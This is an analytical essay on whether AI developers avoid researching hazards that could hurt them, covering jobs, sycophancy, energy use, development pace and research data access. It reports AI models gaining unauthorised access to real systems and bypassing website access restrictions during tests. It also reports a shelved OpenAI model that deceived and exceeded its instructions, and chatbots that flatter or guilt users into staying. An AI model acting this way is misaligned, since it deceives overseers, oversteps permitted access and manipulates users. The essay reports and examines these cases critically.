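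A survey in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) put AI-related job losses at about 3 percent of workers, while 6 percent had moved into jobs that AI created. But the researchers surveyed 1,250 people who were employed at the time, so they missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and hadn't found another.

Outsiders mostly lack information about employers. The usage data Richmond analysed came from consumers, and OpenAI didn't know their occupations. A developer knows which businesses bought its agents, when, and how heavily they used them. With the customers' permission, it could match those records to payrolls and compare hiring at early buyers with hiring at similar firms that bought a year later. This comparison would come much closer to showing which jobs AI removes.

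### Whether keeping users conflicts with helping them

A chatbot that flatters people may keep them coming back while giving them worse advice. If so, reducing the flattery could lower the number of daily users, which investors and advertisers watch. Families have already sued developers over chatbots' treatment of vulnerable users, and plaintiffs could also use a finding that a feature kept people using a chatbot against their interests.

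OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI acknowledged that it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt something was off. It said a trial on a small share of users had suggested that people liked the new version. The New York Times later reported that users in the trial had also been more likely to return daily.

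Myra Cheng and her colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested the conflict more directly in 2025. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They nevertheless rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A developer that judged its models by ratings and repeat use would therefore have chosen the flattering one.

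Companion apps offer a cruder example. In a 2025 study, researchers led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School examined 1,200 of the apps' replies to users who were saying goodbye. About four in ten used tactics such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. In experiments, people who received such replies sent up to 14 times as many further messages. The replies also made some people feel manipulated and want to leave the app, so removing these tactics might help a company keep subscribers over the long term. This doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude does the same.

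Advertising adds another possible conflict. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. It promised that they wouldn't influence answers and that it wouldn't sell conversations to advertisers, and said it didn't optimise for time spent in the app. Anthropic said the next month that Claude would stay free of adverts, partly because they create an incentive to prolong conversations. These are statements of policy, and Anthropic's was also good marketing for a company that relies on subscriptions and business customers.

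Testing OpenAI's promise would take an experiment. The company could show adverts to one randomly chosen group and none to another, then check after six months whether the groups differed in the answers they got, how long their conversations lasted or what they bought. Outsiders can compare answers from test accounts, but they can't follow real customers. Developers routinely run such trials to see which version users prefer, and would only need to add questions about whether people were better off. OpenAI and MIT's trial showed this is possible by randomly assigning some people to a more engaging voice and asking about loneliness, but four weeks of light use is a weak test of the effects of habitual use.

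### Energy and water

Research on how to answer a question with less electricity doesn't threaten a developer, because efficiency saves it money. Measuring total consumption is riskier, because a large figure gives regulators and neighbours a reason to oppose the next data centre.

Google's best-known disclosure concerns efficiency per prompt. In August 2025 it estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, and caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. The method was more thorough than many earlier ones because it included idle machines and cooling. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google also said that energy use per median prompt had fallen to one thirty-third of its level a year earlier.

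In The Verge, Shaolei Ren, who studies computing's water use at the University of California, Riverside, and the energy researcher Alex de Vries-Gao criticised Google's estimate. Google had left out the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. It had also counted the clean power it buys against its emissions, instead of reporting the emissions of the local grids that supply its buildings. The estimate also excluded training, images and video.

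Reporting the median energy per prompt instead of the average can make a big difference. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long research prompt uses 10, the median is 0.24 but the average is about 1.2. A billion such prompts a day would need about 50 megawatts of continuous power, whereas multiplying by the median would give 10. Google didn't say how many prompts it handles, so nobody outside the company could calculate the actual total.

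Other developers' figures are hard to compare with Google's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but didn't explain how he got the figure. The French developer Mistral published a fuller life-cycle analysis that summer and estimated that a page-long answer used 45 millilitres of water, more than 170 times Google's figure. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what each company counted.

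Google publishes its data centres' total electricity use, which rose 27 percent in 2024, but not how much of it AI accounts for. De Vries-Gao used the number of AI chips that manufacturers could produce to estimate that AI might take nearly half of all data centres' electricity by the end of 2025. Such an estimate requires guessing how heavily the chips are used, which the developers know. Environmental reporting in release documents has declined, so a customer choosing a model usually can't compare even the favourable numbers.

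### Whether development should slow

The most expensive answer for a developer would be that it should pause making stronger models, yet developers have recently published a surprising amount that is relevant to whether they should.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. He proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the data give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

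*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Cotra and Denain worked with Cunningham, who was now analysing his former employer's data from outside. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so part of the change may be an artefact.

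Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and wrote that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing.

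But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could respond by doing more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and has safety problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to discover better training methods. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

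A company has an interest in finding fault with a limit on its product, but independent critics make much the same points. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be very capable and still have an infinitely bad score. They want development to slow, and they conclude that the limit would still be worth having, especially with restrictions on new training methods. Kaplan's objections are better reasons to add to a limit on loss than to do without one.

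Anthropic's dealings with METR show more clearly how far it will let others examine the question. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated AI research was under control, and found it inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much.

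Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, was unfavourable to the company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

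Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the same evidence and thought Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Both readings are possible with a range of 1.3 to 3, and the company decides which one its policy follows.

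Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though not its main conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a better reason than most, since helping competitors go faster would worsen the problem under study, but it would also suit a company that wanted to protect trade secrets. METR had at least negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected.

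In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It also promised more access by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Amodei has since written a second essay calling for legislation on the pace of development and has described steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

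The proposals mostly concern limits that would bind every developer. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to its competitors, but it roughly keeps its place if they all pause together. So research on how to measure a common limit costs Anthropic much less than research on whether it should stop now regardless of what its competitors do. Only the developers could supply most of the evidence on whether to stop now, including how capable their unreleased models are and how often those models evade oversight.

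### Sorting the five

No developer has published a full answer to any of the five questions. Developers have come closest on the pace of development, although their work covers how fast AI is advancing much better than whether anyone should slow down. They have partly studied jobs and energy. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal about how people use AI at work but little about which employers then cut staff, and Google has measured the energy used by a typical prompt but not AI's share of the company's total consumption. Developers have largely left outsiders to study the memorisation of whole books and, despite OpenAI's trial with MIT, the conflict between keeping users and helping them.

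The risk of lawsuits fits the order of the list better than fear of lost revenue, which would put pace at the bottom. Authors and bereaved families can sue a developer and demand its internal research, whereas someone who lost a job or lives near a data centre would find it much harder to blame a particular model. Five cases are too few to establish this explanation. For one of them, it is at least as simple to suppose that many people at these companies worry about losing control of AI and chose to study it for that reason.

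## Whether choosing the agenda has replaced suppression

The argument that choosing the questions has replaced hiding the answers needs four premises:

1. Companies suppress findings less often than they used to, or pay more when they do.
2. Choosing what to study can distort knowledge of a hazard as much as hiding a finding can.
3. The gaps in AI developers' research follow the developers' interests.
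4. The public loses more knowledge through unasked questions than through hidden findings.

*Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research* (Varma, 2026) sums up its conclusion in the slogan "control not through prohibition, but through design". Its evidence is mostly about funding. Federally funded research and development in the United States fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.63 percent in 2022, and the private sector now pays for more than 70 percent of the national total. These figures suggest that companies have gained power over the agenda, although the fall looks steeper because 1964 was close to the height of the space race.

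They don't show that companies hide less. Varma's essay opens with a case of prohibition, in which Sheffield Hallam University reportedly halted a human rights project after pressure linked to the Chinese authorities. It also lists non-disclosure agreements and restricted datasets among the methods companies use today.

Agenda-setting could become the main problem even if suppression has not declined. Suppose each deprives the public of 10 units of knowledge a year, and the loss from agenda-setting then grows to 40. Suppression's share of the total loss falls from a half to a fifth, though companies hide as much as before. A critic of AI developers could therefore drop the premise that suppression has declined and still argue that agenda-setting is now the main problem, but not that it has replaced suppression.

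### Whether companies hide less than they used to

Nobody can count the findings that companies have successfully hidden. The public sees only the cases that come out, and their number depends on both how often companies hide findings and how often they get caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies hide 100 findings a year and 5 percent leak, causing five scandals. If companies then hide only 50, but whistleblowers and lawsuits expose 20 percent, there are ten scandals, twice as many as before, even though suppression has halved. A fall in scandals would be just as hard to interpret, because it might mean only that companies' lawyers had become better at keeping findings secret.

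Another difficulty with AI is that there is hardly an earlier period to compare with, because chatbots reached a mass public only in late 2022. The known complaints don't seem to have declined, since the dispute over Gebru's paper dates from 2020 and the reports about Google DeepMind and OpenAI from 2025. But developers also employ many more researchers than they did in 2020, so there are more people to complain.

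The claim that suppression has become riskier is easier to defend than the claim that choosing the agenda has replaced it. Meta's $17 billion settlement and the court orders opening its files give any technology company reason to fear what is in its own archive. They also give it reason to put less in the archive, which is why replacement is plausible. The closest thing to evidence of a switch is Zuckerberg's email after the 2021 leak, in which he wondered whether Meta should study social issues differently. But the internal documents that Judge Williams described, in which lawyers advised removing or blocking research, date from 2022 and 2023. Meta had about as strong a reason as any company to switch from hiding findings to avoiding them, but it appears to have done some of both.

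The tobacco companies also combined the two, starting in the 1950s, which is hard to reconcile with one method giving way to the other.

Companies that choose their research agenda can also be expected to face decisions about suppression. Even a company that carefully picks safe topics will sometimes get an unwelcome result, as the drug companies did when Winkle noticed deadly side effects, and it must then decide whether to suppress that result.

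### Whether an unasked question misleads as much as a hidden finding

Simulations have shown that a company can lead honest researchers to the wrong answer just by choosing which of them to fund. When nobody studies a question, there is no answer at all, and how badly that misleads people depends on what they take the lack of research to mean.

Suppose people think there is a 30 percent chance that a product causes some harm. They assume there is an 80 percent chance that the company has studied the matter, and that it would have found any harm and announced it. When the company announces nothing, they should lower their estimate to:

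(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

The public's estimate is 8 percent whether the company hid a finding or never looked. If it hid one, the evidence in its files points to near certainty, so the public is off by about 92 percentage points. If nobody looked, the best estimate anyone could make is still 30 percent, so the public is off by 22 points. On these numbers, the public's error is about four times as large when the company hides a finding as when it never looks.

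If people had thought there was only a 10 percent chance that the company had looked, its silence would have lowered their estimate only to 28 percent, and the unasked question would hardly have misled them. Unasked questions mislead people most when a company is known for thorough research. AI developers that publish a lot about safety may therefore reassure people about hazards the developers have never examined.

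Choosing topics can also skew a literature in which every article is sound. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a philosopher's essay, makes this point in discussing an open letter, with more than 150 signatories, that asked philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to AI companies. A company that wanted to mislead the public could fund philosophers who sincerely believe that a world without work can still be meaningful. The funding would make their articles more visible without changing their content.

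The same essay argues that such funding hardly matters in philosophy, because most philosophers who write about AI are against it. Journals prefer articles that criticize the technology, grants go to people who can describe an ethical problem, and professors resent having to redesign courses around students who cheat with chatbots. On this view, a few enthusiasts with industry money make the literature less lopsided.

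That may be true of philosophy, where a critic needs little beyond time and a library, but it holds less well where the critic needs a developer's records. Hostile academics can publish many articles on whether friendship with a chatbot is real friendship without finding out what happened to the people who had one. Company researchers and their critics can have opposite biases and still leave the same question unstudied.

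### Six explanations for the same gaps

Developers do little research on some of the questions whose answers could hurt them most, but a gap that suits a company may have a cause other than self-interest. At least six explanations are worth separating, because they predict somewhat different gaps and suggest different ways of closing them.

| Explanation | Where the gaps should be | What should close them |
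|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Hazards with no cheap fix, where the answer could cost sales, lawsuits or freedom to operate | A change in what ignorance costs, even without a new method |
| Difficulty of measurement | Hazards that nobody measures well, outsiders included | A good method, whatever the answer would cost |
| Users' privacy | Questions that need records of identifiable people | Consent, or tools that analyse records without anyone reading them |
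| Researchers' convictions | Hazards that few of the people on the staff worry about | Different staff |
| Law | Hazards that no statute or code tells developers to assess | A new legal duty |
| Leaving it to outsiders | Hazards that anyone can test on a public model | Nothing the developer does, since outsiders should already cover them |

Several of these can be true at once. A developer may find a hazard hard to measure and also be glad of it.

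### What the interviews suggest about motives

The decline in environmental reporting is the best evidence of commercial interest. Developers used to publish figures on energy and emissions, so they know how to, and Reuel and colleagues attribute the decline to changed incentives. One interviewee, who develops evaluations at a Canadian company, called the environment a touchy subject and said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another, who designs models at an American company, said that bias gets reasonable consideration but that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay".

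The remark about bias is the stronger evidence because the speaker was describing something "we" do. The interviewers showed people charts of the falling scores and asked why they thought this was happening, so the answer about the environment is an informed guess about an industry and may not reflect any decision the speaker saw.

Secrecy towards competitors could also explain some of the decline. Competitors could use a model's training energy to roughly estimate its size and the computing power that went into it, so a developer might want to hide that figure even if nobody cared about emissions. In one of Reuel and colleagues' statistical models, reports on open-weight models had about 1.9 times the odds of a higher score for environmental detail. That fits the secrecy explanation, since a company that gives a model away has less to protect. But outsiders can also run an open model and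 measure its energy use themselves, and the effect is less certain in another version of the analysis. Emissions are also technically hard to calculate, because they depend on the local power grid and, according to one interviewee, some suppliers of computing won't even give the zip code of their data centre.

The environmental case fits poorly with the view that agenda-setting has replaced suppression. A company that stops publishing its electricity use still knows the figure, because it pays the bills. It may never have calculated each model's emissions, but much of the information the public lacks is already in somebody's accounts. The clearest sign of interests at work is therefore the withholding of information, which is closer to suppression than to leaving a question unstudied.

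Reuel and colleagues blame a lack of reliable methods in the cases of privacy and the working conditions of data workers and moderators. An interviewee at a French company described designing new frameworks as "incredibly time consuming". This is a fair explanation for privacy and for some questions about labour, such as how much distress moderators suffer from what they see. But developers need no new method to publish how many people label data for a model, in which countries and at what pay, because those facts should be in contracts and invoices.

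Hateful and offensive output gets the most testing, and two explanations fit this equally well. One interviewee thought that companies test for it because it is easier to define and measure than other social impacts. Another, at a university, thought that they do so because they fear for their reputations. Oddly, fear of embarrassment seems to produce more testing of hate speech but less reporting on energy. Perhaps this is because developers can train a model to avoid most hate speech but cannot remove a data centre's demand for electricity that way.

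Comparing companies with organisations that build models without selling anything gives a rough check on the commercial explanation. If profit were the main reason for the gaps, non-profits should report far more than companies, but both averaged 0.56 on the three-point scale for release documents. Universities averaged 0.77 and government bodies 0.36.

On environmental impact, however, universities and non-profits each had more than four times the odds of a higher score than companies, after adjustment for other differences. Non-profits seemed to do worse than companies on whether models perform equally well for different groups. So commercial interest looks like a good explanation for the lack of reporting on energy and a weaker one for many of the other gaps. One interviewee attributed those gaps to resources, saying that non-profits have fewer and so test less widely. That shortage may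 also hide some effect of commercial interest, because a non-profit that wanted to report more might be unable to.

### How far difficulty explains the gaps

Safety research takes much less work when the problem can be measured well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to fix in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way of retraining the model, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, and submitted the result to a separate program that scored it on three to five benchmarks. Another benchmark was kept hidden from the agents to check that they hadn't merely learned to pass the visible ones.

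For all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. These methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults for which the researchers had submitted any. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run. Running five for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips that trained the models.

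The ten faults include deception and power seeking, which matter to people worried about catastrophic risks, as well as social bias, privacy violation and sycophancy. The agents made progress on all ten. This supports the idea that difficulty affects which hazards developers study, because once someone has built a good benchmark for a hazard, even a developer with little enthusiasm for it can spare the effort to work on it.

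In autumn 2025 one interviewee said there were no evaluations for bias, and Reuel and colleagues thought privacy lacked reliable methods. Less than a year later, Chen and colleagues were using benchmarks for both. These benchmarks are narrow. The privacy tests cover whether a model reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't, but not what a company does with its users' chats. Still, if difficulty was the main reason release documents lacked results of this kind, they should start to include them. If the results are still missing in a few years, difficulty will look like a poor explanation.

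All ten faults are things a model does in text, which a program can score in minutes. None is a change in a person, such as growing lonelier over a winter or losing a job. Chen and colleagues picked faults that researchers already studied widely, so their success is weak evidence about neglected hazards. If developers hand more of their safety research to agents like these, work on hazards with benchmarks could speed up while work on the rest does not. Somebody has to decide to build a benchmark and pay for it, so a hazard may be hard to measure in 2026 partly because nobody wanted to measure it in 2022.

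Choosing what to research is harder to automate, and for now people still have to do it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, then tested whether AI models could pick which of two proposals the researchers had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Almost all the models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

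Before any discussion, those researchers' agreement was 53 percent, not much better than chance. Discussing their disagreements and counting only confident judgements raised it to 68 percent. The 77 percent applies only to pairs where they also saw a large difference in quality.

That disagreement gives managers a good deal of freedom. When two competent scientists can't agree which of two proposals is better, a manager can pick the one less likely to embarrass the company without overruling an agreed scientific judgment. Many such choices can skew the research agenda even if nobody has bad intentions. The proposals in *TASTE* all came from prompts about AI safety, many of them derived from projects in Anthropic's own fellowship programme. People would probably disagree more about whether to study deception in models or loneliness in teenagers.

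The hazards that developers do study are the clearest evidence that difficulty doesn't explain their choices. According to Baig and colleagues, research on misaligned AI often involves forecasting the risks of systems that don't exist yet, and detecting deception means correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to a model. Psychologists, however, have had standard questionnaires for loneliness for decades. A company that avoided whatever was hard to measure would have started with loneliness. Admittedly, a six-month trial with teenagers is hard in a way that is unfamiliar to machine-learning engineers, whereas they enjoy arguing about deceptive models. But that explanation has more to do with who works at these companies than with how hard the hazards are to measure.

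### Privacy, convictions, law and the work of outsiders

Privacy explains little about which hazards developers study. OpenAI and Anthropic have both analysed millions of conversations using software, so employees did not have to read them. Privacy is an obstacle to linking those conversations to health records or payrolls, but a company can ask for consent, as OpenAI and MIT did in their trial. Privacy does not prevent developers from studying electricity use, moderators' pay, or how much of a novel a model has memorised.

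Researchers' convictions explain more of the agenda than commercial interest does. Many people at the leading developers sincerely fear losing control of AI, and they have published work on it that could support limits on their own employers, which commercial interest alone wouldn't predict. But convictions are hard to separate from interest, because managers can hire people whose convictions suit the company. Comparing approval rates for research proposals could distinguish the two, though this would require the companies' internal records. If managers approve proposals on dependence as readily as proposals on deception and just receive fewer of them, conviction is the better explanation.

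Two recent laws tell developers which risks to assess. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also asks them to look for other large-scale risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. The law limits that term to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Loneliness, biased hiring and electricity use fall outside this definition.

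A company with a limited budget will first do what the law requires. The interviewee who said that evaluations often run only if they help the business or "if regulation forces us" was describing this. But legal requirements can't explain the older gaps, because the count of safety papers by Delaney and colleagues ended in July 2024 and the one by Strauss and colleagues in March 2025, before either law existed. Developers may have anticipated the rules, or legislators may have based them on what developers were already doing. Company safety policies already concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. If legislators took their list of hazards partly from the companies, the law now preserves priorities that the companies set themselves.

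Comparing research on manipulation and dependence could test the legal explanation. Both can arise in the same conversations, but the European list names only manipulation. If legal duties drive research, studies of manipulation should increase more than studies of dependence from 2025 onwards. Meta's research should also change less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's because Meta declined to sign the code, although the AI Act binds it anyway.

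The figures fit poorly with the last explanation, that developers sensibly leave to outsiders the work that outsiders can do. Outsiders are good at testing public models for bias, offensive content and unequal performance. If developers were dividing the work this way, they would concentrate on what only they know. In the third quarter of 2025, however, release documents averaged 1.36 out of 3 on sensitive content and 1.09 on bias, but 0.18 on environmental costs and zero on labour. Developers reported most on the topics that outsiders could have tested without them. The explanation may still hold for some individual tests, such as checking an open-weight model for memorised books.

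Different gaps therefore seem to have different causes. The missing energy totals and facts about moderators' pay are hard to explain without commercial interest, whether the company fears its critics or its competitors. Commercial interest, unfamiliar methods and the concerns of the staff could each explain the gap on chatbots' long-term effects on their users, and we can't tell from the public evidence which of them are responsible. The third premise is true of some hazards but remains unproven for others.

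### Findings that developers publish against themselves

In 2026 developers repeatedly announced their own failures, which they wouldn't have done if they simply protected their interests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure in July that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity testing, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had made a similar disclosure.

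Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed in October. It describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form and bypassing access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. It briefed the White House, notified each agency, and did not name the organisations in the report. It presented the report as part of an effort to publish such findings more often, in addition to the documents that accompany each model and the regular risk reports its own policy requires.

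Engadget headlined its article *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026), unflattering publicity that a company that cared only about its image would have preferred to avoid.

In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. This meant giving up more than some good publicity, since OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in software engineering and several other fields. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers who tested the model inside the company raised the concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

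This is good evidence against the crudest version of the third premise, because OpenAI's researchers looked for a fault, found it, and got a valuable product stopped. The case is weaker evidence of openness, because OpenAI confirmed the decision the day The Wall Street Journal reported it, though perhaps the company would have explained the missing October release anyway. OpenAI's loss was also limited, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

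The hazards in these disclosures share several features. In each case a model did something its developer didn't want. Customers don't want it either, because an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions is a poor product. Outsiders could have discovered some of the incidents on their own, because a website's owner can see what happened on the server. The developers could also act on the problem. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and OpenAI held the model back. If daily use of a chatbot were found to make some people lonelier, that hazard would have none of these features. The product would be working as designed, server logs wouldn't record the harm, and the remedy might be for people to use the product less.

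Outside access follows a similar pattern. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let four organisations examine its work from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all specialise in testing AI models or working out what happens inside them. The arrangements look serious, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But the programme hasn't so far brought in a psychologist to study users or an economist to study customers' payrolls.

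Developers are also open about some harms to users. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report from October 2026, published together with new protections for teenagers. A year earlier, OpenAI released an improved model alongside its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent. In both cases, the company announced a remedy along with findings that were, or might have been, bad news. This may be sensible, since a company that finds users in danger should act before it writes a report. But the same practice would also delay findings that have no remedy, or keep them from being published.

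The pattern has exceptions. Anthropic let METR report that AI was speeding up the company's own research, a problem nobody knew how to fix, and OpenAI has published estimates of how many jobs AI could automate. Both concern the power of the technology, which may attract investors more than it alarms them. A harder test is whether a developer would publish evidence of a harm to users that had no easy remedy and made the product look worse. Anthropic's study of conversations in which Claude might distort people's judgement comes fairly close, though it measured only the potential for harm.

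Self-critical reports show that developers don't hide everything, and make it more believable that suppression has become less common for this kind of hazard. They can't show how many other findings stayed private.

### Which loss is greater

The fourth premise compares hidden findings with unasked questions, and nobody has counted either. An invented example shows what the comparison would depend on. Suppose companies are hiding ten findings of real harm, each for five years, which makes 50 years of unrecognised harm. Suppose also that answering an unasked question would have a 30 percent chance of revealing an equally serious harm. That harm would go unrecognised for eight years, because when someone asks the question after five years, there is no report to leak and a study may take another three. Each unasked question then adds an average of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 years of unrecognised harm, so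 it would take 21 of them to outweigh the ten hidden findings.

If only half of the unasked questions result from the companies' interests, and the rest from difficulty or lack of staff, the number rises to 42. It would rise again if hidden findings tend to concern worse harms, which seems likely because a company has little reason to hide a trivial finding. But a question can go unasked for much longer than eight years, as with the potentially unsafe chlorine compounds that nobody searched for systematically.

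Anyone can think of a hundred things that AI developers haven't studied, far more than 21 or 42, so the premise is too easy to satisfy unless the count includes only questions that meet the conditions for undone science. That list would be much shorter. It might include loneliness among teenagers who use companion chatbots, the books that commercial models have memorised, AI's share of its makers' electricity use, and job losses at the firms that buy AI agents. Each of these could matter to many people, so the short list might still matter more than a longer list of hidden findings about lesser faults, but nobody outside the companies has the hidden findings to compare it with.

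## What would get neglected hazards studied

A law against hiding results cannot reveal the results of a study that nobody ran, and like other disclosure duties, it could lead companies to study hazards less. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* proposes a milder rule that would make companies disclose which experiments they run, even if they keep the results private. That rule would reveal studies that companies finished and shelved, but not questions that no employee ever proposed.

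Some gaps need disclosure more than research. A legislature could require developers to publish facts they already have, such as who moderates content and what their infrastructure costs, and Reuel and colleagues call for such rules. Finding out whether companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier is harder, because someone has to pay for the study, get the records and choose a design that could detect the harm.

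### Opening the records

Strauss and colleagues propose that developers share data on high-risk uses through a secure connection. The data would include event logs, traces of what the system did to produce its answers, and a file on each model's version, training and known limitations. A researcher who noticed a change in the logs could check whether the change began with a new model. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under non-disclosure agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

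The logs would be differentially private, meaning that software adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in them. This noise mainly obscures rare harms. At a fairly strict privacy setting of ε = 0.1, the usual noise on a count of people has a standard deviation of √2/0.1, or about 14. That is trivial for a true count of 5,000, but it would make a count of 20 badly affected teenagers unreliable. Logs also can't show whether someone became lonelier. To measure that, a psychologist would need to match the logs to questionnaires with the users' consent, which the proposal doesn't cover.

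Strauss and colleagues compare their scheme to the American rule that banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. The law protects banks from lawsuits over reports they make in good faith, but it also forbids them to reveal that a report exists. A close copy of this system would therefore inform regulators but not the public.

The proposal assumes that sharing would be a small burden on developers because they already collect the data in standard formats. That may be true of the engineering, but in Europe, where a law already gives researchers a way to get company data, much of the work has been legal.

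### Europe's data access law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children. Applications opened in October 2025. National regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official said then that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Regulators still hadn't approved any applications by mid-September, according to notes on a conference talk in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

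In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application for TikTok data was rejected. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted to study paid political content after the Romanian presidential election of 2024. They applied on the first day they could and heard almost four months later that they had failed five of seven conditions. They hadn't proved that they were researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator, which decides on applications for TikTok data. They also hadn't said enough about their independence, data security, need for the data, and publication plans.

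Goanta and Iamnitchi partly blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published much guidance. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure for the whole university, including its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer. Even a successful applicant may struggle to publish, because nobody outside the team can check the data. A foundation could help by paying for lawyers, but small universities and campaign groups will still find this route difficult.

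On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and OpenAI must comply with the resulting duties by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. If regulators interpret that function narrowly, the duties might not cover a teenager's months of conversation with ChatGPT. They also don't cover companion apps with fewer than 45 million European users.

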